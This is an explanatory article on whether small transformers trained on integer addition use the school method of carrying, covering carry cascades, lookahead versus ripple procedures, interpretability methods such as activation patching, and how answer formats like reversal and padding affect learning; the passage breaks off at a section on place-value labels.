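# Testing whether small transformers add by the school method of carrying

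## Column addition, carries and the small transformers trained to add

Column addition is the pencil-and-paper method that schools teach for adding whole numbers: line the numbers up, add one column at a time from the right, and carry a one to the next column whenever a total reaches ten. A transformer is the kind of neural network used in present-day language models. Since 2023, several researchers have trained very small transformers almost only on integer sums, then examined their internals to find out how they compute the answers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the procedure inside a trained network from its internal numbers and not just its outputs. Addition suits this work better than most tasks because everybody already knows one procedure that works, so researchers have something definite to look for.

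### The school method

To add 555 and 448 by the school method, a person starts with the units, where 5 + 8 = 13, and writes 3 and carries 1. In the tens, 5 + 4 plus the carried 1 makes 10, so the person writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds work the same way. There are no thousands digits to add, so the last carry becomes the leading digit of 1003.

To state this generally, number the columns from the right, with column 0 for the units. Let a_i and b_i be the two digits in column i, c_i the carry that enters the column from below, and s_i the digit that goes into the answer. Two formulas then cover every sum:

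s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10

c_(i+1) = 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i is at least 10, and 0 otherwise

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit of the column's total. No carry enters the units column, so c_0 is 0. A column's total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1.

| Column | a_i | b_i | Carry in (c_i) | Total | Digit written (s_i) | Carry out |
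|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (thousands) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each formula uses only one column and one incoming carry, but a digit of the answer can depend on all the columns to its right. For example, changing the 8 in 448 to a 4 turns 555 + 448 = 1003 into 555 + 444 = 999, which changes every digit of the answer, including the thousands. This happens because the tens and the hundreds each sum to 9, and a column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. Columns that sum to 8 or less never produce a carry, and columns that sum to 10 or more always do. A carry that travels through one or more columns that sum to 9 is called a cascade, and cascades cause most of the difficulty that trained networks have with addition.

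### Inside a small transformer

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, the units into which software splits a text. In the addition studies, each digit is a token, and so are the plus and equals signs. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, used twelve tokens for three-digit sums: the ten digits, "+" and "=". The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (128 in Kruthoff's models). It also needs some encoding of position, because a 5 in the hundreds place and a 5 in the units place are the same token.

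From there on, each position in the row has its own running vector, the residual stream. The network's parts do not overwrite this vector. They add to it:

stream after a layer = stream before + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but which every layer reads from and writes back to. This makes a network easier to analyze part by part, because the final vector is a sum of contributions, one from each part, and a researcher can remove or replace one contribution and let the rest of the network run.

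An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights that add up to 1 to the positions available to it, and fetches a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The weights depend on the contents of the streams, so a head can fetch from different positions in different sums. Researchers can view the weights as a picture, called the attention pattern. This shows which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them, which Elhage and colleagues stress is a separate matter. Addition requires attention heads because the digits a_1 and b_1 are at different positions in the row, and no other part of the network can bring them together.

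The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after the attention heads and processes each position separately, applying the same transformation at every one. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (often one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Once a head has brought the two digits of a column to a position, the MLP is a natural place to test whether their total is at least 10, though the architecture doesn't require the test to happen there.

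One round of attention plus one MLP makes a layer. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Most of the addition models have one, two or three, with two to four heads in each. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at each answer position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its answer at that position. The network has to learn any method of carrying through training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them over many sums to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right digits low probability.

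### Digits in order, or all at once

Most language models are decoders, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A decoder produces its answer one token at a time. Given "555+448=", it outputs a first digit, appends it to the input, and runs again to produce the next. If the answer is written in the usual order, the first digit is the 1 in the thousands place, which exists only because of a carry that began in the units. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer decoder on five-digit sums in this format and say that it "can't use the human process".

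That is right about the order of writing, but it does not settle the order of computing. By the time the decoder reaches the equals sign it has seen every digit of both numbers, and a head at that position can fetch from the units as easily as from the thousands. The network may even start on the carries while the second number is still coming in. What it cannot do is take as many steps as it likes, because between the equals sign and the first digit there are only as many rounds of attention and MLP as the network has layers. A person who adds two ten-digit numbers works through ten columns in a row. A two-layer network has to get the top digit right with two rounds at that position, plus whatever it prepared earlier. (Some researchers reverse the answer so that the units come first, and a decoder can then write its digits in the order in which a person finds them.)

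In an encoder, every position can attend to every other, including later ones, and the network fills in all the answer positions in a single run. Kruthoff's main models are encoders. Each input consists of three digits, a plus sign, three more digits and three equals signs, and the network outputs the three digits of the answer at the equals signs. Kruthoff kept all sums below 1000 so that the answer would fit in three digits. Because an encoder produces all the digits at once, any order of steps must lie in its layers, where the second layer can use what the first computes. Kruthoff also trained decoder versions with the same components, by next-token prediction, so the two arrangements can be compared.

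### Why addition, and why the obvious answer may be wrong

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) studies arithmetic because, for most things a language model does, nobody knows the correct algorithm, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation of the model is true or merely plausible. For addition, researchers can compute the right answer to any sum, and they know at least one exact procedure and that long cascades of carries are the hard case for it. They can therefore predict which sums a model should get wrong if it uses a proposed mechanism.

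The networks also can't have memorised the answers, at least for longer numbers. Counting leading zeros, there are 100,000 five-digit numbers and so 10 billion sums. Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million of these, about one in 5,500, and it still did well on new ones. The later models of Quirke, Neo and Barez have around 10 million parameters, about a thousandth of the number of five-digit sums. The argument is weaker for Kruthoff's three-digit task, which has only 500,500 sums and a network overparametrised for them. The evidence against memorising there is the network's accuracy on sums that Kruthoff kept out of training.

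So a network that adds well must compute the sum somehow, but not necessarily by the school method. The best-known example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round at 113 as the hours do at 12. The network represented each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies (its Fourier components), in effect as points on circles, and added by rotating round them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks combine the points for the two numbers differently than first proposed, but still represent numbers as points on circles.

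We can't conclude much about column addition from this result, because each number was a single token, so the network had no columns to add and no digits to carry between. The result does show that a trained network can solve a simple arithmetic problem by a method no schoolchild would think of.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two four-layer transformers trained on two-digit addition, one ordinary and one with a penalty that pushes it to use few attention connections. Both give correct sums. In the penalized model, the attention pattern looks much like the school method. The first layer attends to the digits that need adding, and the next attends to the carry only when there is one. In the ordinary model, attention is spread widely and suggests no procedure. That model may still compute the same carries in a less tidy way, but we can't tell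 from an attention pattern whether it does.

### Two ways of intervening

Researchers can test whether a network represents the carry by training a simple classifier to read it off the network's internal vectors, a technique called probing. If the classifier succeeds, the carry is present in some form, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that a representation can pass a probe even if it has no causal role in the network's behaviour. To find out what the network uses, researchers have to change its internal vectors and see how the answer changes.

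Ablation is a blunter method. The researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with zeros or with its average over many sums, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and checks which sums now come out wrong. If the network still gets sums without carries right but fails on those with carries, it needed that head for carrying. Nanda and colleagues used this test on their circles. Removing the few frequencies that the network relied on cut its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved it. A network may never have received zeros from that component during training, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, so some of the damage can come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A component may also be in use even if removing it does no harm, since another may supply the same information. Barez, Wu and colleagues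 (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, name such redundant pathways as a main reason why it is hard to prove strictly that a component is necessary.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests what a component's output represents. The researcher runs the network on one sum, the source, records the component's output, and copies it into the same place while the network runs on another sum, the base. Suppose the base is 52 + 34 = 86, which has no carry, and the source is 17 + 26 = 43, which carries a one into the tens. If the component holds the carry, the base answer should change from 86 to 96, because the network now adds a one to the tens digits 5 and 3. If it holds the finished tens digit, the answer should change to 46. The test is strong because each hypothesis has to predict a particular wrong answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023)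 set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. They score a proposed algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### What would count as the same method

Whether a trained network "adds the way we do" is really three questions, and a network can pass one and fail the next.

A network may give the same answers as the school method. This is the weakest match, since a network could achieve it without using columns at all. Whether the answers match also depends on which sums are tested, because a network can be right on nearly all random sums and wrong on almost every sum with a long cascade of carries.

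The transformer may compute the same intermediate quantities as the school method, above all the carries c_1, c_2 and so on. Correct answers alone cannot show this, even for very simple tasks. To add three numbers, for example, one can add the first two and then the third, or start with the last two, and only the partial sums differ. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies this case, using interchange interventions to test, layer by layer, which partial sums the language model GPT-2 small has formed. Matches of this kind are often partial. According to Barez and colleagues, the set of components that researchers identify for a behaviour typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in it.

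Alternatively, the network may go through the same steps as the school method in the same order. The school method finds c_1, then c_2, then c_3, finishing each column before starting the next. Kruthoff divides the work by kind of operation instead: add the digits in every column, see which totals reach 10, determine where a carried one must go, and add it there. This uses the same quantities as the school method, but the order suits a network that handles all positions in parallel. The difference hardly matters for most sums, but it does for 555 + 448, where only the units column has reached 10 after the first two steps. The third step then has to work out the entire cascade of carries, which a person would work out one column at a time.

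## Turning the school method into testable variables

The claim that a network "carries the one" is too vague to test, because several different rules fit it. In 555 + 448, the digits sum to 13 in the units and to 9 in both the tens and the hundreds. A network that adds a one to a column only when the digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more will carry only into the tens and answer 0903. Another network might also carry out of a column that sums to 9 if the column to its right sums to 10 or more. That network carries into the hundreds as well, but it misses the carry into the thousands and answers 0003. To get 1003, a network has to account for the whole chain of carries.

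All three rules involve carrying, and they rarely give different answers. Two random digits sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45, and to exactly 9 with probability 0.1. On random three-digit numbers (leading zeros included), the rule that uses one lower column therefore gets 91 per cent of sums right, and the rule that uses two gets 99.55 per cent. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that pretrained language models add using a rule with one column of lookahead. The rule's expected accuracy on the leading digit is 97 per cent for two numbers but only 88 per cent for four. Accuracy falls because more column totals leave the carry uncertain: 9 of the 37 possible totals with four numbers, compared with one of 19 with two.

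To test whether a small transformer uses the school method, a researcher has to break the method into quantities that have a definite value for every sum, and specify which columns each quantity depends on.

### Two ways of dividing up the work

Quirke and Barez divide addition into five sub-tasks. Three need only one column. Base Add finds the last digit of a_i + b_i, Make Carry 1 checks whether the two digits sum to 10 or more, and Make Sum 9 checks whether they sum to exactly 9. The other two connect columns. Use Carry 1 adds the carry from the column to the right to the current base sum, and Use Sum 9 passes a carry through a column whose digits sum to 9.

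Kruthoff's four steps each cover all the columns at once: (1) add the digits, (2) compare the totals with 10, (3) find which columns should receive a carried one, and (4) add it. The table puts both descriptions into the same notation.

| Quantity | Definition | Depends on | Quirke and Barez | Kruthoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base sum | (a_i + b_i) mod 10 | column i | Base Add | step 1 |
| Local carry | 1 if a_i + b_i is at least 10, otherwise 0 | column i | Make Carry 1 | step 2 |
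| Sum of 9 | 1 if a_i + b_i is 9, otherwise 0 | column i | Make Sum 9 | no separate step |
| Resolved carry, c_(i+1) | 1 if a_i + b_i + c_i is at least 10, otherwise 0 | column i and all lower columns | Use Sum 9, repeated along the cascade | step 3 |
| Answer digit, s_i | (base sum + c_i) mod 10 | column i and all lower columns | Use Carry 1 | step 4 |

The match is only approximate in places. Kruthoff's step 1 has to produce the full total, not just the base sum, because a base sum of 3 could come from 1 + 2 or from 5 + 8, and only 5 + 8 carries. But a base sum of 9 always means that the total is 9, because two digits can't sum to more than 18. The base sum therefore determines the answer to Make Sum 9, and a probe that finds one of these quantities in a network may be detecting the other.

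Kruthoff doesn't mention column sums of 9 in the four steps, so step 3 has to cover them. The labels Kruthoff uses to sort test sums do distinguish a 9 that receives a carry. Each column gets a 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, a 2 if they sum to 9 and a carry comes in from the column to the right, and a 0 otherwise. This gives 5 classes of three-digit sum, 13 of four-digit sum and 89 of six-digit sum. Nobody can assign a 2 by looking at one column, because the label depends on the incoming carry. If a network's internal vectors cluster by these labels, the network may have computed the cascade by that point, or it may only have detected a column sum of 9 in cases where a carry happened to be coming in.

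### A carry that can stay undecided

Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9 can't both be true of the same column, so together they allow three possibilities. Quirke and colleagues combine them into a single variable, the three-way carry state. Call it T_i for column i:

T_i = 0 if a_i + b_i is 8 or less

T_i = 1 if a_i + b_i is 10 or more

T_i = U (undecided) if a_i + b_i is 9

Like the local carry, T_i depends on one column only. Unlike the local carry, it doesn't treat a 9 as a definite "no". To combine the states of neighbouring columns, Quirke and colleagues define a rule they call TriAdd, in which X belongs to the higher column and Y to the lower:

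TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, and X otherwise

The resolved carry is then c_(i+1) = TriAdd(T_i, c_i), because the incoming carry matters only when a column's digits sum to 9, in which case it passes unchanged to the next column. Since no carry enters the units column, its outgoing carry is 0 when its digits sum to 9. Quirke and colleagues build this into their definition by never allowing column 0 to be U.

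TriAdd is associative, which means that the grouping makes no difference:

TriAdd(TriAdd(X, Y), Z) = TriAdd(X, TriAdd(Y, Z))

To prove it, we consider the three possible values of X, which are U, 0 and 1. If X is U, the left side becomes TriAdd(Y, Z) because TriAdd(U, Y) is Y. The right side is also TriAdd(Y, Z), because TriAdd returns its second argument when the first is U. If X is 0 or 1, the left side becomes TriAdd(X, Z), which is X, and the right side is X whatever Y and Z are.

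Each state can be thought of as describing what a column does to an incoming carry. A column in state 0 always sends out 0, a column in state 1 always sends out 1, and a column in state U sends out whatever it received. TriAdd(X, Y) treats two neighbouring columns as a single block, which is also in state 0, 1 or U. The order of the columns matters, since TriAdd(0, 1) is 0 but TriAdd(1, 0) is 1.

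Because the grouping does not affect the result, one can work out the carries of 555 + 448 from either end. Here T_0 is 1, and T_1 and T_2 are both U.

| Step | Right to left | Left to right, for the top carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c_1 = T_0 = 1 | T_2 = U |
| 2 | c_2 = TriAdd(T_1, c_1) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | TriAdd(T_2, T_1) = TriAdd(U, U) = U |
| 3 | c_3 = TriAdd(T_2, c_2) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | TriAdd(U, T_0) = TriAdd(U, 1) = 1, so c_3 = 1 |

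The base sums are 9, 9 and 3, and adding a carry of 1 to the tens, the hundreds and the empty thousands gives 1003 whether one works from the right or the left. From the right, each carry is final once computed and is used to compute the next. A person working from the left can start before knowing the units but has more to keep track of, because the top carry can't be determined until the units are known, and the carries c_2 and c_1 need their own running values.

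One can also combine the states in a tree, joining neighbouring columns into pairs, pairs into fours, and fours into eights. For eight columns, this finds the top carry in three rounds instead of eight steps. Quirke and Barez write that a cascade requires a time ordering "from lower to higher digits". Their Use Sum 9 sub-task, as they define it, does require this order because it needs a finished carry from below, but addition itself doesn't.

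### The same choice in hardware

Engineers faced this choice when they designed circuits to add binary numbers. The simplest design, the ripple-carry adder, works like the school method. It is a row of identical units called full adders, one for each column. Each full adder takes two digits and an incoming carry, and produces a sum digit and an outgoing carry. It contains two half-adders. The first adds the two digits, and the second adds the incoming carry to the result. Kruthoff compares the two-layer networks to this circuit, matching the first layer to the first half-adder.

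Each full adder needs the carry from its neighbour before it can finish. Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network from Adder's Perspective*, compare the row to a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and passes a state from each step to the next. Both are slow on long inputs because each step depends on the one before it.

A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait. It starts by classifying every column at once. A column can generate a carry by itself, propagate one that arrives, or kill it. In binary these are the columns with two ones, a single one and no ones. In decimal they are the columns that sum to 10 or more, to 9, and to 8 or less, so they are the three-way states 1, U and 0 under other names. Write g_i for "column i generates" and p_i for "column i propagates". With no carry into the units, the carry out of the third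 column is

c_3 = g_2 or (p_2 and g_1) or (p_2 and p_1 and g_0)

For 555 + 448, only the last part of the formula for c_3 is true, because the hundreds and tens propagate and the units generate. The formula contains no other carry, so a circuit can compute c_3 without first finding c_1 or c_2. Jiang and colleagues write out all four carries of a four-bit adder this way, and each formula is longer than the one before.

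In *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, Brent and Kung (1982) arranged the work as a tree to keep long numbers manageable. They defined an operator on pairs (g, p) that does the same job as TriAdd and proved it associative, so they could evaluate the carries "in any order". If each logical operation takes one unit of time, their adder needs 12 units for 8-bit numbers and 24 for 64-bit numbers, compared with 15 and 127 for the serial method.

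The definition of "propagate" is partly a matter of convention. Brent and Kung say a column propagates if exactly one of its two digits is 1, while Jiang and colleagues also count a column with two ones. Both definitions give the same carries, because a column with two ones generates a carry anyway. But circuits built on the two definitions contain different internal signals, so someone looking for "the propagate signal" could find it in one and miss it in the other.

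### What each procedure predicts

All the exact procedures give the same answer to every sum, so accuracy can't show which of them a network uses. This is a general problem with trained networks. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied tasks in which a small state changes step by step, as the carry does from column to column. They proved that transformers can do these tasks in several incompatible ways with far fewer layers than steps. They also trained transformers on 19 such tasks, using sequences of 100 steps. The best network for each task exceeded 99 per cent accuracy, but they did not claim that the networks had found the solutions in their proofs.

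To tell the procedures apart, a researcher has to check which intermediate values exist, and where and when they appear. The last column of the table gives the answer to 555 + 448 if the researcher changes the finished carry into the hundreds, c_2, from 1 to 0 and lets everything that depends on it change too.

| Procedure | Intermediate values | Where and when | Answer after changing c_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
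| Ripple, right to left | Finished carries, each 0 or 1 | Each carry forms after the one below it, and none can form before the units digits are available | 0903 |
| Left to right | Running values that can be U | They start at the top column and settle as lower columns come in, possibly while the network is still reading the second number | 1903 |
| Tree | States of blocks of two, four or eight columns | Each round of combining comes after the last, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length | Depends on which carries the tree reuses |
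| Flat lookahead | Single-column states, then finished carries, with nothing between | All carries form at the same stage | 1903 |

When a carry ripples, c_3 depends on c_2, so removing c_2 changes the hundreds digit to 9 and also removes the leading 1. With flat lookahead, c_3 comes directly from the single-column states, so only the hundreds digit changes. The unaltered answer is 1003 in every case, so a researcher can't use it to tell the methods apart.

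Timing can be informative too. *NCPU* (2026) trained small recurrent networks to add binary numbers, applying the same update over many time steps, and recorded when each answer bit settled on its correct value. Bits with no carry settled after 6 to 9 steps, and bits at the end of an eight-bit carry chain after 33 to 35. The delay grew in proportion to the length of the chain, by 2.6 to 4.4 steps per bit depending on the model, as it would if the carry rippled from one bit to the next. With one internal channel set to zero throughout, one of the 8-bit models still got 90 per cent of additions without a carry right, but only 18 per cent of those with a chain of three or more bits. So a network can learn to ripple carries, at least if it has enough time steps.

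### Why a fixed number of layers rules out rippling

In a single run, or forward pass, a transformer's input goes through each layer once. A chain of steps that each need the previous result can therefore have at most two steps per layer (attention, then MLP), or four in a two-layer network. Fewer of these steps can move a carry from one position to another, because only attention can do that. Rippling needs at least one step for every column, so for a network of any given depth, some numbers are too long to add by rippling.

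More token positions don't make the longest chain of steps any longer, because the second layer at a late position can read what the first layer computed at earlier positions, but not what the second layer computed there. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, make the general point that a transformer of constant depth cannot directly run a loop with an arbitrary number of rounds.

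A network that follows the left-to-right procedure runs out of layers just as quickly, because it updates a running value one column at a time and each update needs the previous one. Quirke and colleagues describe two-layer networks that add numbers of up to 13 digits from left to right. These networks can't be doing a separate update for every column, so they have to resolve several columns at once somewhere.

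One way would be to treat a group of columns as a single step and memorise the result for every combination. With three possible states per column, ten columns have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations, so the number of results to memorise soon becomes very large. Liu and colleagues point out that a network that handles steps in chunks needs a width that grows exponentially with chunk size, unless it exploits some structure in the task.

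Another option is to run the network more than once. Zhou and colleagues note that a decoder already does this as it writes its answer, one token at a time. This helps only if the model can leave the carries until later tokens, which depends on the order of the answer digits. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) instead apply the same block of layers repeatedly before reading out the answer. They give a program that adds two n-digit binary numbers in n + 1 rounds. Each round adds every column without carrying, then saves a carry for the next column wherever there were two ones. The next round adds these carries in the same way. For 011 + 001 (3 + 1), the first round gives 010, with a carry of 010. Adding these gives 000, with a carry of 100, and the next round gives 100, which is 4. Each round handles all the columns in parallel, but a carry still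 moves only one column per round.

A network of fixed depth can still add long numbers. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) cites a circuit that adds several binary numbers at once with only two layers of threshold gates (units that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough). The paper also shows that such circuits can be converted into neural networks. The circuit gets wider, but not deeper, as the numbers get longer.

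The carry into any column comes from the nearest lower column that doesn't sum to 9, because every column in between passes on what it receives. So once a transformer has the three-way state of each column, an attention head can attend to the nearest lower column that isn't U and copy its value in one step, however long the cascade. The carry behaves like a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that each instruction either overwrites or leaves unchanged. Here, states 0 and 1 overwrite the carry and state U leaves it unchanged. According to *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), a two-layer transformer can represent a flip-flop exactly.

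It is less certain whether training finds such a solution and whether the solution works on longer numbers. Liu and colleagues trained transformers that did very well on sequences of the length seen in training, but in the tasks where they also tested longer sequences, accuracy on those sequences fell sharply.

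## Choosing how the sums are written

Before training a network to add, a researcher has to decide how to write the sums, and this choice can change which algorithm the network needs. If the answer starts with its highest digit, the network has to work out any cascade of carries before it writes anything. When the units come first, it can work out each digit from the current column and the one it has just finished.

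### One token per digit, and padding with zeros

A network can only add column by column if it receives the digits separately. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens for large language models, often put several digits into one token and may split similar numbers differently. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues made every character a token in their small models. For GPT-2, which has its own tokenizer, they put spaces between the digits instead, and the model learned addition well.

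Zero-padding adds zeros at the front so that both numbers have the same length and the answer has one more digit. For example, 53 + 448 = 501 becomes 053 + 448 = 0501. If all the sums have the same width, each column stays at a fixed place in the row of tokens, and the first digit of the answer always belongs to the same column. Without padding, the answer to 555 + 444 starts with a hundreds digit (999) and the answer to 555 + 448 with a thousands digit (1003), so the network has to work out the cascade of carries to determine which column its first digit belongs to. With padding, the answers are 0999 and 1003, and the first digit is the carry out of the hundreds.

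Lee and colleagues found that padding improved accuracy with both plain and reversed answers. They later found that a dollar sign at the start and end of each sum could replace the padding. They used the dollar signs in their reversed format but left the plain format without either, as a baseline.

### Reading the carry off the previous digit

In reversed format, 555 + 448 = 1003 becomes 555 + 448 = 3001. Lee and colleagues give two lemmas in favour of this order. An algorithm that writes the highest digit first needs all the digits of both numbers from the start, while one that writes the units first needs only the two digits of the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step.

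There is a gap in this argument, because the carry isn't one of the tokens. A person writes a small 1 above the next column, but a network that outputs only the answer has nowhere to write one. It can still recover the carry from the digit it has just written, because

c_i = 1 exactly when s_(i-1) < a_(i-1) + b_(i-1)

The proof has two cases, depending on the total of column i-1, which is a_(i-1) + b_(i-1) + c_(i-1). If the total is 9 or less, no carry leaves the column, and the network writes the total itself, which is at least a_(i-1) + b_(i-1). If the total is 10 or more, a carry leaves the column, and the network writes the total minus 10. Since the incoming carry c_(i-1) is at most 1, the written digit is then at most a_(i-1) + b_(i-1) - 9, which is less than a_(i-1) + b_(i-1).

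Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, state the same rule as a subtraction. Column i-1 produces a carry if a_(i-1) + b_(i-1) - s_(i-1) is 9 or 10. Otherwise the difference is 0 or -1, so even a crude threshold can separate the two cases.

For 555 + 448, the rule works like this:

| Column | a_i + b_i | What the previous column shows | c_i | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 13 | There is no previous column | 0 | 3 |
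| 1 (tens) | 9 | 3 is less than 13 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 9 | 0 is less than 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (thousands) | 0 | 0 is less than 9 | 1 | 1 |

For 555 + 444, the network writes 9 in the units. Since 9 is not less than 5 + 4, there is no carry into the tens, and the same comparison gives no carry into the hundreds or thousands. The reversed answer is 9990.

The written digit matters only when a column sums to 9. The network has then written 0 if a carry came in and 9 if none did, which is the information missing from the undecided state U. The network only has to look back one column, however long the cascade is. It ripples the carry as a person does, running once for each column, so its number of layers no longer limits the length of cascade it can handle.

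In plain format, the network writes the 1 of 1003 first, before it has any answer digits to read the carry from. It therefore has to work out the chain of carries internally, by some form of lookahead.

Once the network has written the first digit, it can use it to work out the digits below. Since the hundreds sum to 9, the 1 in the thousands means that a carry entered the hundreds, so the hundreds digit must be 0. That 0 means that a carry left the tens, which also sum to 9, so the tens digit must be 0 too. A plain-format network therefore needs to resolve each cascade only once, for the digit just above it, and can then use that digit to find the ones below.

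### How much reversing the answer helps

A network may not use a shortcut that the format makes available. Lee and colleagues compared formats by training NanoGPT, a small decoder with six layers, six heads and about 10.6 million parameters, from random weights on numbers of up to three digits. With plain answers, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the network went from failing to adding almost perfectly as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

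Only the reversed sums had dollar signs, so part of the gap may be due to those. But the gap also grew with the length of the numbers, as one would expect if cascades were the problem. In tests with 5, 7 and 10 digits, the number of examples needed rose with length for the plain format but stayed about the same for the reversed format. Extending a trained network by one digit in the reversed format took between 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the new length, however long the numbers already were. But reversal doesn't always help. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) found that a network of the same size learned reversed answers more slowly than plain ones when it had to add four numbers.

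Prior training can also change whether reversal helps. After fine-tuning on 1,000 additions, the largest GPT-3 model that Lee and colleagues tried got 34 per cent right in plain format and 80.9 per cent in reversed format. But for subtraction, reversal lowered its accuracy from 84.8 to 66 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model had to unlearn the usual order.

Lee and colleagues tested how much the networks relied on digits they had already written. They gave a trained network the first two digits of the answer, with errors, and checked the network's third digit. In one version both digits were random, and in the other the second digit was off by one.

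When the answer is written in reverse, the third digit is the hundreds digit, and the network needs the carry from the tens to get it right. The table compares the network's accuracy on this digit with the accuracy that three ways of finding the carry would give, assuming uniformly random input digits.

| How the network finds the carry | First two digits random | Second digit off by one |
|---|---|---|
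| From the two numbers alone | 100% | 100% |
| From the written tens digit, but only if the tens sum to 9 | 95% | 92% |
| From the inequality, in every column | 70% | 78% |
| Result of Lee and colleagues | 81.26% | 90.47% |

Lee and colleagues take their result as a sign that the reversed-format network relies less on earlier output. It certainly relies on earlier output less than the plain-format network does, but it still depends on it to some extent, or it would have scored 100 per cent. The third digit was never off by more than one, which fits a network that adds the column correctly and sometimes gets the carry wrong. We can't work out the exact rule from these numbers, because rules that give the same answer whenever the written digits are correct can give different answers when those digits are wrong.

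The plain-format network often got the units digit wrong when the digits before it were random, which a person adding by the school method would never do. This digit, the third in the answer, needs no carry and depends only on a_0 and b_0. The network got it right only 49.88 per cent of the time with random digits in front, but 99.85 per cent of the time when the second digit was off by one. One possible reason is that the answers had no padding, so the network may have used the first digits to determine how long the answer was and which column came next.

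Lee and colleagues also tested whether the networks apply one rule to every column, as the school method does. They removed the digit 5 from one column of the training data, then tested sums with a 5 in that column. The reversed-format network got 66 per cent of these right when the 5 had been removed from the units, 94.2 per cent when it had been removed from the tens, and 85.45 per cent when it had been removed from the hundreds. The network had transferred much, but not all, of what it learned about 5 from the other columns.

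### Written-out working and extra tokens

Researchers can also have the network write its carries down. Lee and colleagues tried a short form of working, which lists the digit and the carry for each column before the final answer, and a detailed form that spells out every step. The short form reached full accuracy with 2,000 examples and the detailed form with 1,000, while reversed answers alone needed more than 4,000. But an example with detailed working takes 281 tokens on average, and a reversed sum takes 15. Reversed answers needed the fewest training tokens in total.

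A network may write out carries without using them to reach its answer, so even correct carries don't prove that it adds by the school method. Lee and colleagues trained a network on sums with the short form of working, replacing the digits, the carries or both with random ones but leaving the final answers correct. The network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it had learned to add while disregarding the working.

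Adding a token before the answer seems a simpler way to give the network more time. Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer model whose answers start with a plus sign, as in 12345+67890=+080235. They also changed the random seed and the optimization algorithm. The new model handled a carry through a single column that sums to 9 but, like the first, failed on longer cascades.

In a one-layer network, heads at the plus sign can't read what the network computed at the equals sign. The only information passed between the two positions is the token the network outputs, which is always a plus. In a deeper network, later layers can read partial results from an extra position. Quirke and colleagues also start their answers with a sign, and most of their models, which have two or three layers, resolve long cascades. But they also trained on more examples of such cascades, so we can't attribute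 this success to the extra token.

In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), putting spaces between digits greatly improved multiplication. Six-layer decoders were trained to multiply two four-digit numbers, giving the highest digit first and showing no working. With spaces, the best network got 89 per cent of answers exactly right, and two others got 80 and 78 per cent. The only network trained without spaces got 1 per cent. A decoder predicts each digit at the position just before it. With spaces, that position holds no digit, which may leave it free to hold the carry. To test this for the thousands digit, the researchers replaced the internal vector at that position with one from another multiplication that had a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. When they did this after the fifth layer, the predicted digit changed to match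 the other carry in 84 per cent of cases. Because the column sums usually matched, the vector may have held either the carry or the column's total including the carry. The study also doesn't establish why spaces help, since they give the network more positions for computation as well as positions free of digits. Carries in these multiplications can be as large as 30, so the result may not apply to addition, where a carry is always 0 or 1.

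### Labels that mark place value

Reversing the answer makes the carry easy to find, but the network still has to find the right digits to add. After it has written the 3 in 555 + 448 = 3001 (1003 reversed), it needs the tens digit of each number, and how far back those digits are depends on how long the numbers are.

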